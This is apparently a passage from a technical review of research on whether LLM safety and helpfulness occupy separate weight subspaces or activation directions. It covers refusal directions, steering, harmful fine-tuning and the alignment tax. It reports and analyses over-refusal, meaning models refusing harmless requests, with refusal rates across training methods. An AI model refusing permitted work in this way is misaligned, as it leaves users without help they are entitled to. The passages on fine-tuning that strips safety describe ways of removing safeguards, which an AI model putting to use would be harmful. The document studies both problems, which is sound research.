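|---|---|---|
| uvᵀ, the same update | +1 | 1 |
| −uvᵀ, its exact opposite | −1 | 1 |
| uwᵀ, same output, different input | 0 | 1 |
| zvᵀ, same input, different output | 0 | 0 |

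Squaring removes the sign, so an update and its reversal overlap fully. Two updates that produce the same output change in response to unrelated inputs also overlap fully, although to first order neither affects the other. Two updates with high overlap may therefore reinforce each other, oppose each other or have little effect on each other.

### Mathematics and harm along the alignment directions

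*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of whether safety and utility occupy separate subspaces. The test covered two Llama and three Qwen models whose developers had released both a base and an aligned version. The difference between the two versions' weights is the alignment update, and its strongest directions are the natural candidates for a safety subspace.

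They then fine-tuned each aligned model in two ways, using 20,000 math problems from MetaMathQA as useful training and 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails as harmful training. They measured utility by accuracy on GSM8K. To measure harmfulness, they had GPT-4o-mini score the models' answers to AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, from 1 to 5. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, they should account for much of the effect of the harmful update and little of the effect of the math update.

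The table shows what happened when the researchers kept only the part of each update that lay along the top half of the alignment directions, or along the same number of directions from a random matrix.

| Model | GSM8K before → after | Alignment half | Random half | Harmfulness before → after | Alignment half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 → 61 | 55 | 53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
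| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 72 | 65 | 64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 81 | 76 | 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 → 36 | 25 | 22 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 → 30 | 26 | 25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The alignment directions outperformed the random ones on both tasks in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a change along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether the training data are useful or harmful. They describe safety as "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model".

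The results rule out a subspace that belongs to safety alone, but the alignment directions did not affect harmfulness and mathematics equally. On average, the alignment half produced 47 per cent of the full gain in mathematics and 54 per cent of the full rise in harmfulness, while the random half produced 35 and 30 per cent. The alignment half's advantage over the random half was therefore about twice as large for harmfulness as for mathematics, and it was at least as large for harmfulness in every model. These percentages are rough, since the full gain in mathematics was only 7 points in Qwen2.5 7B, but the alignment directions may affect safety somewhat more than utility.

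The updates had no more of their energy in the alignment directions than in random ones. The share of energy that survived projection rose linearly with the number of directions kept, at the same rate for alignment and random directions and for useful and harmful updates. Rounding may explain this. The researchers loaded the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and used a learning rate of 0.00001. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart. If training also stored the weights in this format, most steps would be lost to rounding and only very small weights would change. Those weights are scattered over the whole matrix, so the update would spread its energy over all directions, whatever the model was learning.

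### Removing the alignment directions

The reverse experiment is more relevant to filtering out harm. Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20 per cent harmful data into the mathematics problems, trained on the mixture, and then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell. This filter did worse than removing random directions, because it reduced harmfulness at about the same rate but lowered mathematics accuracy more.

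The published tables for this experiment don't match that description. Scores rise from near the aligned model's level to near the fine-tuned model's as the share of directions increases, and the captions call the projections parallel. The tables therefore appear to report what happened when the researchers kept the directions. If so, they show a weaker version of the asymmetry above, small enough that it may be noise. The alignment half produced more of the full effect than the random half did, by about 8 percentage points for harm and 4 for mathematics.

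The alignment update is also an imprecise candidate for a safety subspace, because it includes all the developers' training after pretraining, including instruction tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore made a second candidate by training base models on only the safe answers in BeaverTails. The results were similar, but this test is weak because the training hardly made the model safe, so the update is a poor guide to where safety lies. It lowered Llama 2's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the developer's aligned version scored 1.74. The resulting model also solved only 2.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems, which leaves little utility to study. Ponkshe and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the test in Llama 3.2 1B, using DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF data.

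Projection is unlikely to have merely damaged the models. MMLU accuracy stayed at 61 to 62 per cent in Qwen2.5 1.5B and at 64 to 65 per cent in the 3B model under every projection. Both models also refused only 3 to 6 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts.

Averages over a whole network can hide a layer that behaves differently, as the per-layer cosines showed. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated both projection experiments in Qwen2.5 1.5B one layer at a time, testing ten layers spaced about three apart. Safety did not separate from learning mathematics in any of them. This is the most direct evidence against a special layer where the two separate, although it covers a single small model. Projection in only one of 28 layers may also change behaviour too little to reveal a moderate difference.

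### Which updates resemble each other

A safety subspace might lie somewhere other than the alignment directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. They reasoned that alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so both should use the safety subspace if one exists, while training on mathematics should not.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was never the largest in any layer of the five models. The useful and harmful updates overlapped more. In the models the researchers had safety-trained themselves, the largest overlap was between the safety and mathematics updates. This is stranger, because the safety and harmful data both came from BeaverTails and might have been expected to share at least a format.

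Part of the resemblance between useful and harmful updates probably comes from how the researchers trained them. Both started from the same aligned model and used the same optimizer, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The alignment update, by contrast, came from a company's much longer training run. Comparing two harmful updates trained on different data would show how large the overlap can get when the objective is the same. Without that comparison, there is no upper reference value for judging the other overlaps.

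The measure also can't show conflict, because it ignores sign. Ponkshe and colleagues reverse the sign of the alignment update before comparing it, so that it represents a loss of alignment, but this doesn't change the overlap. Their finding that mathematics and safety share directions is therefore also what we would expect if mathematics training pushed the weights back along the path that safety training took. The sign doesn't affect their conclusion about separability, but it matters a great deal for finding where the two objectives oppose each other.

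### Low-rank gradients

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study gradients, which have a sign. They report that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while utility gradients span a much broader space, and that the two sets of gradients are often negatively correlated. They also find that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction.

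In attention heads, however, Cai and colleagues found that the average cosine between safety and utility gradients was slightly above zero, and that only about half of the heads showed any opposition. Both papers can be right, because Cai and colleagues measured utility with MMLU questions, while Zhang and colleagues used downstream fine-tuning tasks.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied such gradients in *Safety at One Shot*, a companion paper with the same lead author. They paired harmful requests with refusals and computed the gradient of the usual next-token loss. They then applied SVD to it in every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, separately for the four attention matrices and the three MLP matrices. A few directions dominated the gradient in every matrix. The table gives the share of the gradient's energy in the top k directions for four models.

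| k | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% | 98% | 98% |

These matrices have thousands of directions, so the concentration is real. How much it has to do with safety is less clear. The gradient for one example is a sum of products δhᵀ, one per token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. The paper's standard example asks how to bypass system security checks and answers with a two-sentence refusal. A question and answer of that length about cookery would also have a gradient of very low rank. (The published shares are still below 100 per cent at k = 100, so they probably come from longer inputs or from many examples together.)

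Refusals are also short and repetitive, whereas solutions to mathematics problems are long and varied. Some of the difference in rank between safety and utility gradients would appear between any stock phrase and any varied text. A good control would be a polite stock phrase unrelated to safety, such as thanking the user for an interesting question. If its gradient had as low a rank as a refusal's, low rank would be a property of stock phrases in general rather than of safety.

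*Safety at One Shot* also compares the gradient of one refusal with the average gradient of 256 refusals from 11 categories of harm. The overlap, measured with nearly the same formula that Ponkshe and colleagues used, ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across three general examples and four models. It was high in all layers and highest in the deepest ones. This overlap is far above chance if the calculation used about 20 directions from each gradient, but less impressive if it used a thousand or more.

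### One refusal against a hundred harmful examples

The strongest result in *Safety at One Shot* is behavioural. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K mixed with 100 harmful examples, and the model then complied with 93.6 per cent of harmful requests. Training it for ten passes on a single refusal reduced this to zero, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 84.7 per cent. Mistral and Qwen also returned to about their original level of safety or slightly better, and lost 0.1 points of accuracy.

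The step that restored refusals greatly improved safety and barely affected mathematics, which suggests that the two were not strongly opposed at that point in training. Adding more refusals noticeably lowered performance on the users' tasks and improved safety only a little. The researchers also restored safety without training, by multiplying the top directions of the safety gradient by a coefficient and adding them to the weights. About 20 directions were enough. With a coefficient below 0.8 the model remained unsafe, between 1.0 and 1.2 it became safe again, and above 1.2 it began to refuse harmless requests. So the same directions can leave utility intact over a short distance and reduce it over a longer one, as expected given that gradient arguments hold only for small steps.

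How well the repair worked also depended on which refusal the researchers used. A corrupted Llama 2 repaired with one refusal about illegal activity complied with 0.6 per cent of harmful requests. The figure was 16.4 per cent with one refusal about malware and 15.2 per cent with one about tailored financial advice. If the choice of example matters this much, a single direction cannot account for all of the model's safety.

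### The claim of an isolated subspace

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for separation in *LSSF*. They describe a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is "isolated from the model's general capabilities". They aim to repair a model that has lost its safety through fine-tuning on a user's task.

Training an aligned model on 500 harmful answers makes it unsafe, and reversing that update gives a safety vector, which should make a model safer when added to its weights. An earlier method, RESTA, added the whole vector to the damaged model. Zhou and colleagues suspected that parts of the vector also suppress general ability. They ran the aligned model on 128 harmful requests with refusals, recorded the output of each linear layer, and applied SVD to the outputs. In each layer they kept the leading output directions, with the number depending on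 how evenly the energy was spread, and added only the part of the safety vector along those directions.

The table shows results after fine-tuning on two tasks, sorting news articles and sorting questions by topic. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of AdvBench requests the model refused.

| Repair | Llama 3.1, news | Llama 3.1, questions | Qwen2.5, news | Qwen2.5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
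| None | 86 / 4 | 63 / 4 | 91 / 9 | 68 / 20 |
| Whole safety vector | 69 / 51 | 25 / 33 | 92 / 99 | 63 / 94 |
| Low-rank part (LSSF) | 85 / 100 | 64 / 100 | 92 / 100 | 68 / 100 |

In Llama, the projected vector repaired the model, but the whole vector left it broken. In Qwen, the whole vector worked nearly as well as the projected one. The Llama result shows that one can separate the part of an update that restores refusals from a part that ruins topic sorting.

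This does not show that the remaining part is isolated from general ability. Zhou and colleagues compute the subspace from harmful requests alone, so nothing in the construction separates it from general ability. The leading directions of a layer's output on harmful requests may well be the same as those on any English text. Running the same SVD on ordinary requests and measuring the overlap would test this directly. Topic sorting is also an easy test of utility. A model can move some way along a shared direction and still tell sports news from business news, just as the one-refusal repair left GSM8K performance intact.

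### A small subspace inside a large one

Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish low rank from isolation. If safety gradients use 20 directions and utility gradients use 2,000, all 20 may be among the 2,000. Ponkshe and colleagues set two conditions for a safety subspace. Safety-related updates should lie mostly inside it, and unrelated updates should lie mostly outside it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues find that gradients meet the first condition, but the negative correlation they report requires utility gradients to lie partly in the safety subspace, which violates the second. Their results therefore support Ponkshe and colleagues over *LSSF* on isolation.

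Broad utility training could also gradually reduce safety even when the measured conflict between the two gradients is small. Suppose that safety depends on one direction, and that every step of utility training has length 1 and equal-sized components along 2,000 orthogonal directions, including that one. The component along the safety direction is then 1/√2000, or about 0.022. Even if it always points against safety, the cosine between the two gradients is only −0.022, which most studies would record as no conflict. But after 1,000 steps the weights have moved about 22 units against safety, compared with about 0.7 units along a typical other direction if the signs of the other components vary at random from step to step.

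This is an idealized case, and real training need not push against safety so consistently. Still, it shows that neither a small cosine nor a large overlap is enough to answer the question. It would be more informative to project the utility gradient onto the safety directions, keeping the sign, and to repeat this throughout training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues use a similar projection in a training method that removes the conflicting component. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also builds a method around a "safety-sensitive subspace".

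Low-rank gradients are also compatible with the evenly spread updates that Ponkshe and colleagues reported. A gradient is the slope at one setting of the weights, while an update is the sum of hundreds of steps from different data. They also used a form of Adam, whose rescaling generally turns a low-rank gradient into a higher-rank step.

### Whether different data find the same weights

A safety subspace would be of little use if it changed with the prompts used to find it. Li and colleagues, who could not reproduce the safety layers, argue that a real safety region must meet three conditions: changing it must change the model's safety, changing it must not affect other abilities, and different safety datasets must lead to the same region. They found that earlier work had tested the first two to some extent but not the third.

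The overlap figures given earlier for individual weights come from two weight scores in Wei and colleagues' paper. SNIP is based on changes in the loss, and Wanda is based on changes in a layer's output. The table lists the two separately and adds the methods that select neurons and LoRA weights.

| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten regions | After removing utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
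| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of a matrix | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 8B | LoRA weights | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, Mistral 7B | LoRA weights | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The overlap across ten datasets can be low even when most of the weights each one selects are the same. Suppose that each dataset selects equally many weights, that 80 per cent of them are common to all ten, and that the other 20 per cent are unique to that dataset. If the size of one region is 1, the datasets share 0.8 out of a total of 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8, an overlap of 0.29, which is close to SNIP's lowest value. If some of the other weights recur, the same overlap implies a smaller common share, but that share cannot fall below the overlap itself. An overlap of 0.29 therefore means that between 29 and 80 per cent of each region is common to all ten.

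The near-zero result for Mistral may come mostly from how NLSR compares LoRA updates rather than from safety. LoRA stores an update as the product of two thin matrices, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. NLSR compares the matrices instead of their product, so two training runs that arrive at the same update can look different.

Directions may also be more stable than individual weights. *Safety at One Shot* suggests this, since the directions it obtained from one refusal overlap with those from 256. But Llama 2 7B Chat wrote all of those refusals, so they probably resemble one another more than the data from different sources do.

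The drop in overlap after removing utility components is the most direct evidence on whether safety and utility are separate. With SafeNeuron in Llama 2 7B Chat, the overlap across datasets fell from 0.62 to 0.16. The neurons that every dataset selects are therefore mostly ones that ordinary requests also use, presumably because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. The neurons that matter only for safety, which a developer could freeze without reducing utility, vary most with the choice of data.

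## Are refusal and helpfulness separate directions in the activations?

Understanding a request and deciding to refuse it are hard to tell apart in a model's weights. They are easier to tell apart in its activations, because researchers can read the hidden state at any layer and token and check whether the model represents a request as harmful before it decides to refuse.

### How researchers estimate a direction

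The hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B at one token is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector of length 1. To find the direction for some property, researchers usually run the model on one set of prompts that have the property and another set that lack it. They average each set's hidden states at the same layer and token, and subtract:

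$$v = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\|\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}\|}$$

Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the averages are (5, 3) for harmful requests and (5, 1) for harmless ones. Then v is (0, 1), because the averages differ only in the second number. The inner product of v with a new request's hidden state gives the request a score, and a score near 3 suggests harm. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of v to the hidden state while the model answers, which they call steering. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) and earlier studies report that refusal depends heavily on a low-dimensional set of such directions.

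The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, including irrelevant ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones. The classifiers were almost perfect from the earliest layers, before the model could have done much processing. The prompts came from different datasets, and the researchers suspect the classifiers were detecting differences in wording.

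### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In a chat model's prompt, a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with that at the last token of the whole prompt. The most informative prompts were those where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

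At the end of the request, the activations were grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they were grouped by whether the model accepted or refused. A model can therefore correctly represent a request as harmless and still refuse it by mistake.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests makes the model refuse, so refusals alone cannot distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

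The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a direction that only promoted refusal words would not produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is a refusal word. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction also changed the model's answer to a plainly harmful request from "Certainly", which was correct, to "No". The direction therefore seems to promote "No" whether or not the request is harmful. In comments on the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the researchers accepted that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. Neutral answers such as A and B would make the test fairer.

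Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its representation of harm. This suggests that helpfulness and harmlessness are more likely to conflict in the model's decision to refuse than in its recognition of harm. The evidence is indirect because it comes from activations, not from the objectives' gradients.

### At what depth the directions separate

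In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it peaks around layer 12 of 32 and drops through layers 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5 7B, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises sharply only at the last layer.

Both directions are computed from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, but at different tokens. A low cosine similarity between them therefore shows that the model represents the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts differently at two nearby tokens, but not that one direction represents harm and the other refusal. The evidence for those labels comes from harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses, such as those Zhao and colleagues used.

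For the model's answers, Chua and colleagues derived one direction by contrasting harmful answers with harmless ones, and another by contrasting refusals with harmful answers. The cosine between the two directions fell in Llama from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27, but rose in Qwen from 0.42 to 0.69. The depth at which recognizing harm separates from refusing therefore depends on the model, and on whether the directions are measured on the prompt or the answer.

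### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is the most direct way that harmlessness training reduces helpfulness, and it may have its own direction. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) computes one vector for mistaken refusals and another for proper refusals, then removes the part they share from the mistaken-refusal vector. Removing all of the shared part left the model too cautious about ambiguous requests, such as how to cut off a fish's head, so the method lets users adjust how much is removed. This suggests that refusals of ambiguous requests depend partly on what the two vectors share.

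Maskey and colleagues studied over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, using harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making a poisonous gas. They computed one direction for over-refusal and another for refusal of harmful requests, in both cases subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts the model had answered. At layer 17, the cosine between the two directions was 0.41, which they describe as partial overlap.

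The directions for proper and mistaken refusals are both measured from the average for answered prompts, and this shared reference point raises their cosine by itself. If three group averages are equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two sides that meet at any corner have a cosine of 0.5. The two directions could therefore have a cosine of 0.5 even if proper and mistaken refusals were no more similar to each other than to answered prompts, so a cosine of 0.41 is weak evidence that they share anything specific.

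Over-refusal also seems to vary with the task. At layer 12 the prompts clustered by task, and the harmless prompts that the model refused lay within their task's cluster, close to prompts it answered. The main sample has only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, but Maskey and colleagues report similar results with more tasks. In one test, a more selective correction, fitted to each task, eliminated over-refusals but also reduced the rate of proper refusals from 65 to 30 per cent.

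In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, including refusals of hate speech and of questions that lack necessary information. The cosines between the directions for these refusals were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Nearly all the directions had the same reference group, so these values are again about what unrelated categories would give.

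Their steering results are more informative. Steering towards refusal along any of the 11 directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification.

Adding the same vector to every prompt should have this effect. Suppose a model refuses any request whose harm score exceeds a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, the model refuses 84 per cent of harmful requests and 16 per cent of harmless ones. Steering in effect lowers the threshold. At a threshold of 0, the model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests but also 50 per cent of harmless ones. If training instead raised the average score of harmful requests to 4, a model with a threshold of 2 would refuse 98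 per cent of harmful requests and 2 per cent of harmless ones.

On this picture, the two objectives conflict over the threshold for refusing, and less is lost in any compromise if the model gets better at recognising harmful requests. But better recognition helps only with harmless requests that look dangerous. When the model correctly recognises a request as harmful and people judging helpfulness would still want it answered, the conflict is only over whether to refuse.

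### Overlapping activations

Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no separate safety subspace in the weights, also looked for one in the activations. They ran models on 5,000 mathematics problems and on 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful sets, BeaverTails and the hate-speech detection dataset ToxiGen. They recorded the hidden state of the last generated token and compared the highest-energy directions of each set, using the same overlap measure as for the weights. They averaged the results over layers between 65 and 90 per cent of the way through the network.

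Every pair of sets overlapped more than chance would predict. Sometimes the mathematics problems overlapped more with a harmful set than the two harmful sets did with each other. This is good evidence that no large region of activation space is specific to harmful prompts.

Overlap between the subspaces of harmful and useful prompts does not rule out a single direction that separates the two sets, because that direction may hold very little of the energy. Suppose the hidden states of both sets vary along the same 50 directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. Along a 51st direction, harmful prompts all sit at +1 and useful prompts at −1. This direction holds one part in 5,001 of each set's energy. An analysis that keeps 99 per cent of the energy discards it and finds complete overlap, even though the sign of a prompt's position along it classifies every prompt correctly. Even if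 the analysis kept the 51st direction, it would count that direction as shared, because the overlap measure ignores sign.

The last generated token is also an odd place to look for recognition of harm, since the model has already finished its answer. A more direct test would train a linear classifier on activations at the end of the request, using harmful and harmless prompts about the same topics, and then apply it to a different dataset of harmful prompts.

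### The angle between safety and capability

Even if a safety direction exists, moving along it may change other abilities. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, expresses this cost as an angle. Let v be the safety direction at one layer and c the direction in which some capability improves fastest, both of length 1. Training shifts the hidden state by a vector δ whose length cannot exceed a budget B. To first order, safety changes by ΔS = v·δ and the capability by ΔC = c·δ. If α is the angle between v and c, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

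$$\Delta S = \Delta C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta C^2}$$

Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the projection of v onto the capability subspace, which contains the directions of all the capabilities one cares about. With a single capability, τ is cos²α.

If capability is held fixed (ΔC = 0), δ must be at right angles to c. Only the part of v at right angles to c, which has length sin α, can then contribute to safety, so the safety gain is B sin α, or B√(1 − τ), compared with B if capability were free to change.

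| Angle | Tax rate | Capability change from a full safety step | Safety gain kept with capability fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.50 | +0.71B | 71% |
| 80° | 0.03 | +0.17B | 98% |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 100° | 0.03 | −0.17B | 98% |
| 135° | 0.50 | −0.71B | 71% |

Young describes an angle near 0 as the hardest case and writes that at a tax rate of 1 "any safety gain requires capability loss". Under Young's definitions, this is true only at 180 degrees. Because c points towards more capability, safety and capability rise together at an angle of 0. Increasing safety reduces capability only above 90 degrees, but the tax rate doesn't show this because it is a square, which removes the sign. Below 90 degrees there is no reason to hold capability fixed. PCGrad does take the sign into account.

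Small conflicts with many capabilities can add up. If 50 capability directions are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of −0.1 with the safety direction (an angle of about 96 degrees), the tax rate is 0.5. Holding all 50 capabilities fixed then leaves only 71 per cent of the safety gain.

Young also applies the geometry to helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose their directions have a cosine of −0.36, and a reasoning direction has a cosine of +0.6 with helpfulness and −0.6 with harmlessness. Preserving reasoning means removing its component from both directions, which leaves two vectors at right angles, so the measured conflict disappears. Young concludes that preserving such a capability improves the trade-off, but the trade-off improves only relative to the smaller gains that each objective can now make. The largest equal gain for both objectives is 0.57B with or without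 this restriction, and no restriction could increase it.

The theory assumes that safety and capability correspond to linear directions, that shifts are small, and that one average shift can represent all prompts. Young does not measure any angles. The cosines reported above correspond to angles of about 84 degrees between harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 (Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1) and 66 degrees between proper and mistaken refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, but neither angle is between safety and a capability. An angle close to 90 degrees would also be unsurprising, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular.

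### Late peaks and middle layers

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared how three kinds of training affect refusal in the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and the third was ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the table, "harmful" is the percentage of 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, that drew a harmful answer. "Over-refusal" is the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused.

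| Training | Llama harmful | Llama over-refusal | Gemma harmful | Gemma over-refusal | Qwen harmful | Qwen over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 6.0 | 72.1 | 0.4 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Supervised | 34.3 | 59.6 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning did worst of the three on both measures in every model. Much of its over-refusal was therefore avoidable, and the other methods apparently taught the models to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This improvement may have weakened other abilities, since Gemma scored 40 to 44 per cent on a set of MMLU questions after training with reasoning and 53 to 55 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is also less controlled than Nguyen and colleagues suggest, because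 ORPO used a different set of 11,179 prompts and they counted over-refusals by matching phrases, which could miss a refusal that follows a passage of reasoning.

They copied hidden states between paired harmful and harmless prompts, one layer at a time, to find where refusal arises. The effect on refusal peaked in late layers in all three models, regardless of how they were trained. By contrast, CAST's conflict scores cluster at about layers 10 to 25, and Chaudhury's transplants had their largest effect in the middle of the network.

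The late peak may partly reflect the method, because copying the last token's state at the final layer exactly reproduces the other prompt's next-token probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues examined individual heads and MLPs only in the five layers with the largest effects, so most of the components they identified were bound to be late. Maskey and colleagues also found the most influential heads for over-refusal in late layers, but copying the output of any one head changed the decision in at most 3 of 49 cases.

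Steering was more effective at somewhat earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish "recognition" layers, where the refusal direction is largest relative to the hidden state, from "execution" layers, where copying has the most effect. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering towards refusal at recognition layers 22 to 26 of 42 reduced harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points at the execution layers, which lay between 27 and 40. The middle-layer and late-layer findings are compatible if the model computes its decision over the middle layers and turns it into words in the late ones.

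Steering is also a rough test of whether refusal is separate from general ability. Gemma's MMLU scores hardly changed at steering strengths up to 20, but the Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 35.5 per cent to 0 at a strength of 10. Nguyen and colleagues infer that safety and utility are at right angles in Gemma and partly overlap in Llama.

Llama must have stopped giving usable answers to score 0, since guessing among four options would give about 25 per cent. A strong enough push towards refusal could cause this by itself, so the score is not a sign of lost knowledge. The same strength can also have very different effects in different models. Joad and colleagues chose a strength of 100 to induce refusals in Gemma 2 9B but only 2.5 in Llama 3 8B, so 20 may be a mild push in Gemma and 10 a very strong one in Llama. A fairer comparison would steer each model until its refusals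 of harmful requests had risen by the same amount, and then compare the losses on MMLU.

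## Do last-layer gradients misrepresent the conflict?

Comparing layers requires gradients from all of them. Many researchers compute only the final layer's gradients and use them to represent the rest, a shortcut called the last-layer proxy. The proxy can be wrong because the last layer can show a strong conflict that earlier layers lack, or show none when the conflict in earlier layers is strong.

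### Why researchers stop at the last layer

Backpropagation computes gradients from the network's output backwards, so a method that needs only the last layer's gradient can stop there. The savings are largest when the method needs a separate gradient for every training example. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) backpropagates through only the last layer to save memory and computation, then compresses the gradients with a random projection before storing them.

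*InfCLIP* (2026), which scores training data for a model that matches images with captions, notes that many works use last-layer gradients as a proxy for the full gradient. It finds that the last layer gives similar scores if that layer's matrix is close to orthogonal, meaning it nearly preserves lengths and angles.

### What GradNorm and the MGDA bound measure

The shortcut is older in multitask learning. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) adjusts the weight on each task's loss during training so that the tasks learn at similar rates. It measures gradient norms on part of the network, "generally chosen as the last shared layer", and with that choice training on indoor scenes took only about 5 per cent longer. GradNorm uses that layer to determine which task's gradient is too large, but it ignores the angle between gradients, so it can't detect gradient conflict.

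Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, do use directions. They start from the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which looks for the weighted average of the tasks' gradients that has the smallest norm. If that norm is zero, no direction lowers every loss to first order. Otherwise, a small step against the average lowers them all. MGDA needs a separate backward pass through the shared layers for each task, and Sener and Koltun avoid this with an upper bound. Let θ be the shared weights, Z the activations that the shared layers pass to the tasks' own heads, and a_t the weight on task t. Then

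$$\Big\|\sum_t a_t \nabla_\theta L_t\Big\|^2 \le \Big\|\frac{\partial Z}{\partial \theta}\Big\|^2 \, \Big\|\sum_t a_t \nabla_Z L_t\Big\|^2$$

The first factor on the right does not depend on the task weights, so one can drop it and minimize the second. This requires only the gradients at Z, which a single backward pass can compute for all tasks.

The bound guarantees less than Sener and Koltun state. If the average gradient at Z is zero, so is the average over the shared weights, and the reverse also holds when ∂Z/∂θ has full rank. The two versions then agree on when no common improvement is left. Sener and Koltun also claim that the step from the bound lowers every loss in all other cases, but their proof wrongly treats aᵀb ≥ 0 and aᵀMb ≥ 0 as equivalent for any positive definite matrix M.

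A small example shows how the step can fail. Suppose there are two shared parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that Z = (θ₁, 2θ₂), and that the two tasks have gradients (3, −1) and (−1, 3) with respect to Z. By symmetry, minimizing the bound gives the tasks equal weights. Their gradients with respect to the parameters are (3, −2) and (−1, 6), which average to (1, 2). Moving against that average with step size α lowers the second loss by 11α but raises the first by α. The original MGDA would use task weights of 0.65 and 0.35 and lower both losses by 3.2α.

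The approximation still worked well in Sener and Koltun's experiments. On the 40 facial attributes in CelebA, it cut training time from 430 hours to 16, and the average error was 8.25 per cent with it and 8.33 per cent without it. Gradients at the representation can therefore be good enough for choosing task weights, but these results are not evidence that they give the right cosine for any layer.

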